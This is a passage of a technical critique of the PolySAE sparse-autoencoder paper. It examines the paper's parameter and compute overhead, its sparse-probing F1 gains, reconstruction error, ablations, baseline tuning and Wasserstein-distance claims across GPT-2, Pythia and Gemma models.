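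One published parameter count does not fit the formula. In a design ablation, Koromilas and colleagues start from a polynomial decoder with a shared full-rank projection, listed at 37.7 million parameters, and reduce it by 65% to 13.3 million through low-rank factorisation. The smaller count matches PolySAE's decoder without the encoder. But raising $R_2$ and $R_3$ to 768 in the formula gives only 14.4 million, so lowering both ranks to 64 would remove less than 8% of the parameters. Three separate 16,384 × 768 matrices would have 37.7 million parameters, so the starting design probably had one matrix for each order. In that case, most of the reduction came from sharing one matrix, not from lowering the ranks.

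### The overhead for each model

Dividing the extra parameters by the size of an ordinary SAE, and leaving out the biases and scale factors, gives a simple approximation:

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx \frac{d + R_2 + R_3}{2\,d_{sae}}$$

The overhead therefore grows with the dimension of the language model's activation vector and shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. All the counts and percentages below are calculated from the full formula, the published ranks and a dictionary width of 16,384. Koromilas and colleagues give a percentage only for GPT-2 Small, which has the lowest overhead of the four.

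| Model | $d$ | $R_2 = R_3$ | Extra parameters | Overhead | Overhead from $C_2$ and $C_3$ alone | Ordinary features with the same parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 64 | 688,130 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 448 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 128 | 1,310,722 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 640 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 4,718,594 | 7.0% | 0.8% | 1,152 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 128 | 5,898,242 | 7.8% | 0.8% | 1,280 |

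The share of $C_2$ and $C_3$ is the same for the three larger models because it depends only on the ranks and the dictionary width. The increase from 3.9% to 7.8% comes entirely from $C_1$.

The parameter overhead matters more in narrow dictionaries. Koromilas and colleagues varied the width from about 2,000 to 16,000 features in one experiment. On GPT-2 Small, a PolySAE with 2,048 features and interaction ranks of 64 has 22% more parameters than an ordinary SAE of the same width, which is enough to affect a comparison.

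### What would the same parameters buy in an ordinary SAE?

Each feature in an ordinary SAE has $d$ encoder weights, $d$ decoder weights and one bias. For GPT-2 Small this is 1,537 parameters, so PolySAE's extra parameters equal the parameters in about 448 more features. A comparison at equal parameter count would use PolySAE with 16,384 features and an ordinary SAE with 16,832.

The extra features would probably make little difference to reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fits a formula that predicts the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 from their width and number of active features. With 64 active features, increasing the width from 16,384 to 16,832 features lowers the predicted error by about 0.3%. The formula may not transfer exactly to GPT-2 Small, but the effect would be hard to notice even if it were several times larger. Parameter count alone is therefore unlikely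 to explain any large difference between PolySAE and an ordinary SAE at this width.

The interaction terms add almost no work for someone who only wants to read features. The encoder is the same size in both designs, and reading features after training doesn't require the decoder. PolySAE's rescaling step uses the length of each feature's decoder output, but these lengths are fixed after training and can be stored as 16,384 numbers. The interaction terms add more work when a researcher reconstructs activations, for instance to put them back into the language model.

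### Memory and training time

Koromilas and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a PolySAE on GPT-2 Small under the same conditions, using 300 million tokens and a single GPU.

| | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (median) | 11.96 GB | 13.15 GB | +10.0% |
| Training time | 90.0 min | 108.2 min | +20.2% |

System memory and CPU use hardly changed. Koromilas and colleagues call the overheads modest, which is fair for a run of under two hours, but both overheads are much larger than the 2.7% increase in parameters.

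The extra parameters account for only about 1% of the additional 1.19 GB of memory. During training, each parameter requires four stored numbers: its value, its gradient and the two running averages used by Adam, the optimisation algorithm. Each number takes four bytes, so the 688,130 extra parameters take up 11 MB.

The rest must come from intermediate results or working space. One possible source is the rescaling step, which feeds the decoder a separate code for each of the 16,384 features. If the software stores these codes as one full matrix, it takes 1.07 GB. This is only a guess, because Koromilas and colleagues don't break the figure down. In a wider dictionary of 65,536 features, the same matrix would take 17 GB. It would be easy to avoid, because the projections for a code with a single active feature are just one row of $U$.

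The new matrices don't account for the extra 18 minutes either. They add about 2.7% to the multiplications for each token, in line with their share of the parameters, but the average training step went from 74 to 89 milliseconds. The rescaling may account for some of that increase, and the QR retraction of $U$ after every training step is another likely cause.

By the usual operation counts, QR retraction for GPT-2 Small adds about 7% to the arithmetic of an SAE training step with dense matrices. Its share of the time is probably higher, since GPUs generally run QR decompositions less efficiently than large matrix multiplications. For Gemma-2-2B at the same batch size and width, retraction would add about 21%. The operation count for retraction grows with $d_{sae}d^2$, while that for an ordinary training step grows with $d_{sae}d$ times the number of tokens in the batch. Widening the dictionary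 therefore leaves these percentages almost unchanged.

A larger batch reduces retraction's share of the arithmetic, because retraction happens only once per step. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a setup that trains 65,536 features on 4,096-dimensional activations from a layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, in batches of 32,000 tokens. With interaction ranks of 128, a PolySAE in this setup would have 3.3% more parameters, and retraction would add about 5% to the arithmetic of each step.

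The ordinary SAE processed 3.3 million tokens a minute and the PolySAE 2.8 million. The ordinary SAE's speed looks normal. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 13 minutes for an SAE run of 50 million tokens on an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, which is about 3.8 million a minute. The comparison is rough because dictionary widths and hardware may differ. It is also unclear how much of the 90 minutes, if any, went into running GPT-2 Small to produce the activations. If some did, that time is the same for both designs, so the slowdown in training the SAE itself would be more than 20%.

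The extra time needed to train PolySAE could train far more than 448 additional features in an ordinary SAE. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which covers SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps, with other settings fixed. With 20% more time, an ordinary SAE could have about 3,300 more features or train on about 60 million more tokens. The formula fitted to GPT-4 predicts that the additional features would reduce error by about 2% if both SAEs train to convergence. That is still a small gain, but an ordinary SAE with about 19,700 features would be a stricter baseline than one with 16,384.

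### How many interaction directions are enough?

In the rank test on GPT-2 Small, Koromilas and colleagues varied $R_2$ and $R_3$ while keeping $R_1$ at 768. Reconstruction stopped improving beyond a rank of 64, so they concluded that more capacity was unnecessary in this setting.

Saving parameters is not a strong reason to keep both ranks at 64. Raising them to 128 would add 98,304 parameters, or 0.4% of an ordinary SAE. Raising them to the maximum of 768 would bring the total overhead to 7.0%, which is still less than Gemma-2-2B's overhead at its published ranks. The case for 64 directions therefore depends on the test and on the hope that fewer directions will be easier to interpret.

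Reconstruction error is a limited guide to choosing the rank. A pair of features that occurs on one token in a hundred thousand contributes almost nothing to the average error, even if the decoder represents it badly. A higher rank could therefore represent many rare pairs better without visibly reducing that average. Testing whether higher ranks produce more pairs with a recognisable joint meaning would be more informative, but it would take much more work.

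The test also covers only GPT-2 Small. Koromilas and colleagues describe interaction ranks between 6% and 11% of $R_1$ as empirically optimal. GPT-2 Small (8.3%) and Pythia-1.4B (6.3%) are within that range, while Pythia-410M (12.5%) is above it and Gemma-2-2B (5.6%) is slightly below it. The three larger models all use a rank of 128, which looks more like a convenient round number than the result of tuning each one.

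### Wider dictionaries and longer training

Koromilas and colleagues did not measure memory or training time for the other three models, or train any dictionary wider than 16,384 features. That width is at the low end of current practice. Google DeepMind's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to the SAEs for one of the Gemma 3 models, lists widths of roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million, and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. The largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4, has 16 million features.

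If the ranks stayed the same, PolySAE's parameter overhead for Gemma-2-2B would fall from 7.8% to 2.0% with 65,536 features, 0.5% with 262,144 and 0.1% with about a million, because the extra matrices would stay the same size while the rest of the autoencoder grew. The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the width, so a million features would form about 4,000 times as many pairs as 16,384 do, and all of them would share the same 128 quadratic directions. The ranks might have to rise to keep the interactions useful, but they can't exceed $d$, so the overhead with a million features could reach at most 0.3%. At that width, PolySAE would be limited by the number of distinct directions it can have rather than by the parameters they add.

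Testing this would take a lot of compute even without product terms. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also reports that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-2 Small grows roughly as the width to the power of 0.6. A dictionary 64 times as wide would therefore need about 12 times as many tokens and nearly 800 times the compute. The 90-minute run for an ordinary SAE would then take about seven weeks on the same GPU, assuming it had enough memory. If product terms increased the training time by 20%, they would add about ten days.

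SAEs in large collections are also trained on much more text. Those in *Gemma Scope* (2024), an earlier collection for Gemma 2, were each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the Gemma-2-2B PolySAE. The collection contains more than 400 SAEs and took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. At that scale, increasing training time by a fifth would use a lot more compute, and developers would have good reason to look for a faster way to keep $U$ orthonormal.

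## Do single features predict labels better?

Koromilas and colleagues found that PolySAE scores higher than an ordinary SAE in all 12 comparisons when a classifier may use only one feature, with an average gain of 8.3 F1 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large and consistent, but it is much less clear that the product terms cause it. The average gain falls to 5.5 points when the classifier may use five features. With TopK, which gives the best ordinary SAEs, it falls to 0.8 points. No published experiment separates the effect of the products from the effect of the other changes to the decoder.

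### How sparse probing works

The scores come from a benchmark suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built because reconstruction error at a given sparsity had proved a poor guide to how useful features are. One of its eight tests is sparse probing, which measures how well a few features predict a label that people have given to a text, such as its language or the profession of the person it describes. For the question "is this text in French?", the test with one feature works as follows:

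1. The language model and the SAE process a few thousand labelled texts, each cut to 128 tokens. For each text, the test averages every feature's activation over the tokens.
2. For each feature, it compares the mean activation on French texts with the mean on the other texts, and keeps the feature with the largest difference.
3. It trains a logistic regression on that feature alone. With a single input, this amounts to learning a cut-off for the average activation.
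4. It scores the resulting classifier, or probe, on texts that were not used in training.

Karvonen and colleagues use 35 questions from five datasets, with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for each question. The test also has versions that use two and five features.

None of these steps use the decoder. Chanin (2026) confirmed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma-2-2B SAE, so that each feature had the wrong direction. The SAE could no longer reconstruct anything sensible, but its five-feature probing accuracy went from 85.8% to 85.7%, a change well within the noise.

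PolySAE's product terms are all in the decoder, so they can raise a probing score only by changing what the encoder learns during training. Koromilas and colleagues suggest this might happen when a concept's direction shifts with its context. An ordinary SAE needs several features to represent such a concept, each for one kind of context. In PolySAE, the product terms could account for the shift, so a single feature could represent the concept in every context. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a probing score alone can't test it, because any other change that gave the encoder broader or cleaner features would also raise the score.

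### Results with one feature

The experiments cover all four language models with each of the three sparsifiers. Each sparsifier has 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens, or 300 million for GPT-2 Small. The labels come from six classification tasks: professions in short biographies, news topics, languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl), programming languages on GitHub, and the sentiment and product category of Amazon reviews.

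| Model | Sparsifier | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 67.1 | 77.9 | +10.8 |
| | BatchTopK | 65.7 | 78.0 | +12.3 |
| | Matryoshka | 65.7 | 77.7 | +12.0 |
| Pythia-410M | TopK | 71.2 | 77.0 | +5.8 |
| | BatchTopK | 65.0 | 77.3 | +12.3 |
| | Matryoshka | 64.2 | 74.6 | +10.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | TopK | 75.9 | 81.9 | +6.0 |
| | BatchTopK | 64.6 | 76.4 | +11.8 |
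| | Matryoshka | 64.4 | 72.1 | +7.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 67.7 | 68.4 | +0.7 |
| | BatchTopK | 64.8 | 69.4 | +4.6 |
| | Matryoshka | 60.9 | 65.6 | +4.7 |

Each score is the mean F1 over the six tasks. The average score rises from 66.4 for the ordinary SAE to 74.7. Koromilas and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 8%, meaning percentage points. The relative improvement is about 12%.

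The average gain is 11.7 points for GPT-2 Small, 9.5 for Pythia-410M, 8.5 for Pythia-1.4B and 3.3 for Gemma-2-2B. It shrinks as the models get larger, which would be worrying for a method meant for much larger models. But four models are a small sample, and they differ in more than size. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B were trained on web pages, and those for the Pythia models on a broader mixture of text. The layers also differ, from the exact middle of Pythia-1.4B to almost three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B.

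Of the four models, Gemma-2-2B is probably the best guide to practical use. Karvonen and colleagues found that tests based on human labels gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They attribute the difference to weaker representations of concepts such as professions in small models, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

PolySAE scores higher in 65 of the 72 comparisons. Four of the seven exceptions are on Gemma-2-2B, including the largest drop, from 71.1 to 56.4 for Amazon sentiment with BatchTopK.

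The gains are very uneven across tasks. Identifying the language of a text improves by 15.7 points on average. Classifying news topics, programming languages and professions improves by about 8 points each, and the two Amazon tasks improve by about 5. Language identification accounts for almost a third of the total gain. On Gemma-2-2B it accounts for most of the gain, and the other five tasks improve by only 0.7 points on average.

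That pattern is hard to connect to the argument from "Starbucks", because whether a text is in French is far from a compound meaning. The result is consistent with the idea that product terms absorb shifts in context, since a feature for French has to cover every subject people write about in French. But then the benefit would be broader features for simple concepts, which is a different claim from finding how complex concepts arise from simple ones.

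### What does an F1 score of 67 mean?

F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. A score is only meaningful when compared with what a useless probe would get, which depends on how many of the texts are true cases.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each dataset into questions about one class against the rest. They say that at least a fifth of the texts belong to the class in question but don't give the exact share. Reported accuracies suggest that it is close to half. If it were only a fifth, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time, yet probes on individual entries of Gemma-2-2B's activation vector average only 65%, and Chanin measured an average of 70% for single features of a public GPT-2 Small SAE.

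On balanced data, a probe that always predicts "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 score of 66.7. Eight of the 12 ordinary SAEs in the table score below that, as does one of the 12 PolySAEs. The features of these SAEs may still be informative, because logistic regression doesn't directly maximise F1. A feature that is active on half of the French texts and almost nothing else is useful for finding French, but its low recall gives it a poor F1 score.

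This makes F1 a risky measure for comparing two designs. Given 100 French texts and 100 others, one probe might label 50 of the French texts and 10 of the others as French, while a second labels 90 and 50. Both classify 140 of the 200 texts correctly, for an accuracy of 70%, but their F1 scores are 62.5 and 75.0. The difference is larger than PolySAE's average gain, and it comes entirely from how readily each probe labels a text as French.

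PolySAE's gain could include an effect of this kind. A broader feature with higher recall is arguably desirable, since splitting and absorption both reduce recall, but it may also produce more false alarms. Koromilas and colleagues report only F1. Accuracy, the usual SAEBench score, would help show whether it does, as would AUC, which measures how well a feature ranks true cases above false ones across all cut-offs.

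Probes on untrained features also score surprisingly high. Chanin replaced the encoder of a Gemma-2-2B SAE with random directions and adjusted the threshold to keep the number of active features the same. Probes using five features reached 74.4% accuracy with this random encoder and 85.8% with the trained SAE, so training added only about 11 points. Chanin also cites Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that random baselines matched trained SAEs on sparse probing. Testing a PolySAE with a random encoder would show how much of the 74.7 average comes from training.

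### Does the better score cost accuracy of reconstruction?

The product terms don't improve reconstruction. Each cell below gives the mean squared error of the ordinary SAE, then that of PolySAE. The errors are comparable within a row but not between rows, because activations have a different scale in each model.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
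| Pythia-410M | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 → 1.65 | 1.58 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.64 |

With TopK and BatchTopK, PolySAE's error is higher in seven of eight cases and equal in the other. With Matryoshka, it is lower in three of four. Koromilas and colleagues call the errors comparable, which is fair, since no change is larger than about 6%, excluding Pythia-410M, where rounding hides the real difference.

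The higher error is still surprising for a more flexible decoder. PolySAE includes every ordinary SAE as a special case, so with ideal training it would fit its training data at least as well. Either training reached a worse solution than one available without product terms, or the SAEs needed longer to converge. Whether or not the product terms improve the features, they did not make the reconstruction of the activations more accurate.

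Small differences in squared error might still affect how the language model behaves. To check this, SAEBench puts the reconstructed activations back into the model and measures its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model predicts the next token well. Karvonen and colleagues define the recovery as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. A value of 1 means that the reconstruction does no damage.

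For GPT-2 Small, the recovery is 0.992 or 0.993 for both designs. Across all 12 pairs, PolySAE is within 0.003 of the ordinary SAE, sometimes above and sometimes below. A high recovery is fairly easy to reach, because setting a whole layer to zero ruins a model. If doing so raised the loss from 3 to 11, a recovery of 0.993 would correspond to a loss of 3.06. But the same scale applies to both designs, and there is no sign that PolySAE reconstructs less faithfully in exchange for its probing scores.

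### With five features, most of the gain over TopK disappears

Koromilas and colleagues also report how much each mean F1 score rises when the probe can use five features. Adding these increases to the one-feature scores gives the five-feature scores below.

| Model | Sparsifier | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 82.3 | 84.7 | +2.4 |
| | BatchTopK | 79.3 | 84.5 | +5.2 |
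| | Matryoshka | 79.9 | 84.5 | +4.6 |
| Pythia-410M | TopK | 81.4 | 86.8 | +5.4 |
| | BatchTopK | 77.1 | 88.5 | +11.4 |
| | Matryoshka | 74.9 | 85.0 | +10.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | TopK | 86.1 | 88.5 | +2.4 |
| | BatchTopK | 74.3 | 87.0 | +12.7 |
| | Matryoshka | 75.5 | 86.4 | +10.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 84.6 | 77.6 | −7.0 |
| | BatchTopK | 77.4 | 82.2 | +4.8 |
| | Matryoshka | 72.1 | 75.3 | +3.2 |

PolySAE is ahead in 11 of the 12 pairs, and its average lead across all 12 is 5.5 points. The average lead is 8.5 points with BatchTopK and 7.2 with Matryoshka, but only 0.8 with TopK, or 3.4 if Gemma-2-2B is excluded.

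Koromilas and colleagues use the same figures to argue that PolySAE concentrates meaning in fewer features. PolySAE's score rises less than the ordinary SAE's in nine of the 12 pairs, which they take as a sign that the first feature already contains most of the relevant information.

A smaller rise is partly to be expected from a higher starting point, since a probe that begins at 78 has less room to improve than one that begins at 67. As a share of the remaining distance to 100, PolySAE's rise is smaller in six of the twelve pairs and larger in the other six. The three GPT-2 Small pairs support the argument on either measure, but the three Pythia-410M pairs support it only when the rise isn't adjusted for the starting point.

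The Gemma-2-2B pair with TopK shows the problem most clearly. With one feature, the two designs score almost the same, 67.7 for the ordinary SAE and 68.4 for PolySAE. Adding the next four features raises the ordinary SAE's score by 16.9 points and PolySAE's by 9.2, which leaves PolySAE 7 points behind. This is one of the best examples of concentration by the published criterion, but PolySAE's features are the worse set for detecting a concept.

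A concept with a single clear feature is easier to recognise, name and steer, so a person inspecting a dictionary may reasonably care more about one feature than about five. Karvonen and colleagues focus on one-feature probes for this reason. They also cite research suggesting that some concepts spread over several features. For those concepts, a single-feature score would penalise an SAE for describing the model correctly.

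### Are the product terms responsible?

Koromilas and colleagues tested their design choices on GPT-2 Small by building up the decoder in steps, ending with the TopK PolySAE from the main results.

| Decoder | Parameters | Error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with shared projection | 37.7 million | 0.58 | 76.0 |
| Low-rank factorisation added | 13.3 million | 0.53 | 75.0 |
| Orthonormal columns added | 13.3 million | 0.55 | 77.9 |

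They conclude that low rank makes the decoder more efficient but loses one point, and that orthonormality more than makes up for the loss. They report that the final design beats the starting design by 2.9 points, but by their own numbers the lead is 1.9 points, and 2.9 is the lead over the low-rank version.

All three decoders have product terms, while the ordinary TopK SAE, with an F1 of 67.1, has none. Most of the gain, 8.9 points, appears between the ordinary SAE and the first decoder in the table. If that decoder had a separate matrix for each order, as its parameter count suggests, its linear part was close to an ordinary decoder, and the products are the most obvious cause of the rise. If it already used one shared projection for everything, as its name suggests, this step added the products and changed the form of the linear part at the same time.

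Orthonormality alone contributes 2.9 points of the total 10.8-point gain. It does not involve interactions, so it could help an ordinary SAE just as much. The factorised linear term, in which a single change to $C_1$ moves all 16,384 decoder directions at once, could do the same. Neither changes which linear dictionaries are possible, but both change how training proceeds, which affects the encoder.

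The missing experiment is to train a decoder with the same orthonormal $U$ and the same $C_1$, but with both scale factors fixed at zero. A score of about 67 would mean that the products explain the gain, while a score of about 77 would mean that the gain has nothing to do with feature interactions. The run would take less than two hours on GPT-2 Small.

### How strong are the ordinary SAEs?

The size of the gain also depends on the quality of the baseline SAEs, and some of them look weak. On Pythia-1.4B, the BatchTopK baseline scores 64.6 and the TopK baseline 75.9, although BatchTopK differs from TopK only in allowing a more flexible number of active features. On Europarl, the same TopK SAE scores 97.8, BatchTopK 74.0 and Matryoshka 70.2. Evidently, one feature can identify a language almost perfectly at this layer, but the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs either lack such a feature or have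 one that the selection rule misses.

PolySAE raises the BatchTopK score on Pythia-1.4B to 76.4, half a point above the ordinary TopK SAE. Much of its gain in this case could therefore come from fixing a problem in the baseline. The same may be true elsewhere, because PolySAE gains an average of 5.8 points with TopK, where the ordinary SAEs are strongest, and 10.3 with BatchTopK.

The ranking of the baselines also differs from earlier results. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B, including at 64 active features. In the PolySAE experiments, the ordinary Matryoshka SAE has the lowest score on that model, almost 7 points below TopK. Karvonen and colleagues used an earlier layer and a dictionary four times as wide, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference makes it more likely that the Matryoshka baseline in the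 PolySAE experiments was undertrained or badly tuned.

Koromilas and colleagues used the same constant learning rate for every SAE and describe no separate tuning for the ordinary designs. SAEBench's own SAEs use the same peak rate, but the rate rises gradually at the start of training and falls to zero over the last fifth. Shared settings are a sensible default, but they can favour a design whose best learning rate is closer to the shared one.

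Comparing the best ordinary SAE for each model with the best PolySAE avoids some of this problem. PolySAE's average gain is then 6.2 points with one feature and 2.4 with five. On Gemma-2-2B, though, the best ordinary SAE is 2.4 points ahead of the best PolySAE when five features are used.

The selection rule may also contribute to the difference. It chooses the feature whose mean activation differs most between the classes, which favours features with large activations. Suppose one feature averages 5 on French texts and 4 on others, varying widely within each group, and another averages 0.5 on French texts and is never active on others. The rule chooses the first, although the second is the better detector. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work found that the rule does about as well as more complex ones. But a decoder that changes the relative scale of the features can change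 which one the rule picks, and an orthonormal $U$ limits how long each feature's row can be. Choosing the feature by its accuracy on the training texts would remove this effect. It would also show whether part of the gap between one-feature and five-feature scores comes from poor first choices in the ordinary SAEs.

### Could the difference be noise?

Koromilas and colleagues give no error bars and no results from repeated training runs, so we have to estimate the noise from other work. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For one-feature probing on a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 features, he concluded that two single-run scores must differ by at least 3.5 points of accuracy for the difference to be reliable. All 12 of PolySAE's one-feature gains are larger than that except the 0.7-point gain on Gemma-2-2B with TopK. The comparison is approximate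 because PolySAE's gains are measured in F1, while Chanin's threshold is for accuracy.

It also leaves out the variation between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and a different variant scored best on one-feature probing each time. Differences of two or three points between single runs, such as those in the design ablation, therefore deserve little confidence. The result doesn't overturn a gain of 10 points, because these variants were much more alike than an ordinary SAE and PolySAE are.

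Random variation also wouldn't favour PolySAE 12 times out of 12. A poorly chosen learning rate for the ordinary SAEs or a scale effect in the selection rule could produce that result, and repeating the runs with new seeds wouldn't reveal either problem.

A more reliable version of the test uses 113 labelled datasets instead of five and tunes each probe by cross-validation. In Chanin's repeated runs, its threshold for one-feature probes was 0.4 points, about a ninth of the standard test's. It was also one of the few measures of feature quality that distinguished between his Matryoshka variants. Running the 12 PolySAE pairs on it would show whether the gain extends beyond six tasks, and in particular beyond language identification.

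A precise score might still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested the benchmark on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs on them and compared their probing scores with how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. For labels that corresponded to a single known feature, the rank correlation between one-feature accuracy and the closeness of this match was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For labels that combined two or three features with "and" or "or", the correlation was about 0.5.

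A higher probing score is thus moderately good evidence of a better dictionary, at least for ordinary SAEs. We can't tell from the test whether the same is true of a decoder with products, because the artificial activations were plain sums of features. There are exceptions even among ordinary SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues got their best one-feature scores from the oldest design, which used an activation penalty and had more than 200 active features per token, even though it was the worst at preserving the language model's behaviour.

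### Sparser codes and narrower dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity, because many scores depend strongly on the number of active features. Koromilas and colleagues did this for dictionaries of about 2,000 to 16,000 features. PolySAE had a higher one-feature F1 than an ordinary SAE at every level of sparsity, and its scores varied less with dictionary width. They conclude that PolySAE can compete with an ordinary SAE while using fewer active features.

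This is one of the better pieces of evidence in the paper, since it rules out the possibility that 64 active features happened to suit PolySAE. The gap was widest when many features were active, which fits an explanation based on products, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of active features. But the ordinary SAE may also get worse as more features become active, for reasons unrelated to interactions. Comparing it with the factorised decoder without products would help here too. If that decoder's lead over the ordinary SAE grew in the same way, the number of pairs would not be the explanation.

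The claim about sparser codes also needs qualifying, because PolySAE's advantage is smallest where the codes are sparsest, and the sparsest codes are often the easiest for people to interpret.

### Are probes on SAE features useful at all?

All of these comparisons are between SAEs. Someone who only wants to know whether a text is in French can skip the SAE and train a logistic regression on the language model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two approaches, with discouraging results for SAEs.

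The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a "quiver of arrows" procedure for measuring what SAE probes add for someone who already has other methods. The researchers trained several ordinary probes on each task, chose the one that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The change in test AUC measures the practical benefit of having an SAE.

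The researchers expected SAE probes to do worse when data were plentiful and classes were balanced, since an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and this is what they found. They had hoped that SAE probes would do better where a probe on all the activations is hard to train, because a short list of meaningful features should make the right pattern easier to find from few examples. According to Chanin, however, SAE probes also did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test texts differed from the training texts. He adds that Google DeepMind got a similar negative result on a safety-related probing task.

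Readers of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* on the forum LessWrong raised two objections. The first is that using the same layer for every task is unfair to SAE probes. A model may represent a concept with a few clean features at one layer but not at another, and a bad choice of layer hurts a probe on a handful of features much more than a probe on the whole activation vector. The first objection also applies to the PolySAE experiments, which use one layer per model. The second is that the results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover features that nobody had thought to look for, because a supervised probe needs labels for a known concept.

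The second objection is the better defence of SAEs, and of PolySAE. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing as a diagnostic test rather than a practical application. A high one-feature score is a good result because it means the dictionary contains a feature close to a concept people recognise, even if another method would classify the texts more accurately.

Koromilas and colleagues do not report probes on raw activations, so it is unknown how much PolySAE narrows the gap in probing performance between SAE features and raw activations. The SAEBench tasks have 4,000 training texts per question, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on raw activations do better on tasks of this kind. The *sae probes* library runs the larger benchmark on both SAE features and raw activations, with separate settings for scarce data and unbalanced classes, so the comparison would need little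 new code.

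## Are the classes really further apart?

Koromilas and colleagues also measured how far apart two classes of text are in the SAE's features. The distance was larger for PolySAE in all 72 comparisons, usually by a factor of two to five, and they take this as evidence that its features separate the classes better. But their measure, the 1-Wasserstein distance, grows in proportion to the activations, so a feature with larger activations gets a larger distance even if it distinguishes the classes no better. Judging by the published figures, this seems to account for much of the increase.

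### Comparing whole distributions

A class-conditional distribution describes how a feature's activation varies over the texts of one class. A feature for French, for example, has one distribution on French texts and another on all other texts. A one-feature probe uses only whether the activation is above or below a cut-off, so a text just above the cut-off counts the same as one far above it. Koromilas and colleagues were concerned that a probing score might partly reflect a favourable cut-off, so they added a measure that compares the whole distributions.

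The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature, it is the area between two curves:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big|F_P(t)-F_Q(t)\big|\,dt$$

Here $F_P(t)$, the cumulative distribution function of class $P$, is the share of its texts with an activation of at most $t$.

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 1 on four English texts, and 1, 1, 2 and 2 on four French ones. Moving each English value up by one gives the French values, so the distance is 1. The formula gives the same result. Between 0 and 1, $F$ is ½ for English and 0 for French, and between 1 and 2 it is 1 for English and ½ for French. The gap is therefore ½ over a length of 2, so the area is 1.

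The average activation also differs by 1 between the two classes, because the distance equals the difference in means whenever the two curves don't cross. The curves probably don't cross for many features that detect a label, since their activations tend to be higher across the whole range. For these features, the distance is the quantity the probing test already uses to choose its feature.

The distance adds information beyond the difference in means when the curves cross. For example, if a feature's activation is always 1 on one class, and is 0 or 2 equally often on the other, the means are equal but the distance is 1.

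### The reported distances

The published distances are in thousandths. These four comparisons cover most of the range of results:

| Model and sparsifier | Task | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, TopK | Language (Europarl) | 19.0 | 35.2 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B, TopK | Language (Europarl) | 1.6 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | News topics (AG News) | 2.7 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
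| Pythia-410M, BatchTopK | News topics (AG News) | 0.3 | 4.4 | 14.7 |

Koromilas and colleagues summarise the increase as roughly 2 to 10 times. Of the 72 ratios, 67 are in that range, two are slightly below it and three are above it. The median is about 3.5.

The largest ratio, about 15, is imprecise because the ordinary SAE's distance is reported as only 0.3. The unrounded value could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, so the true ratio is between about 12 and 18. The ratio also depends as much on the baseline as on PolySAE. The ordinary TopK SAE for the same model has a distance of 1.2 on this task, and PolySAE's 4.4 is less than four times that.

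Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the probing gains come from better-separated classes, not only from favourable decision boundaries. This conclusion would follow if the two designs' activations were on the same scale.

### Larger activations give larger distances

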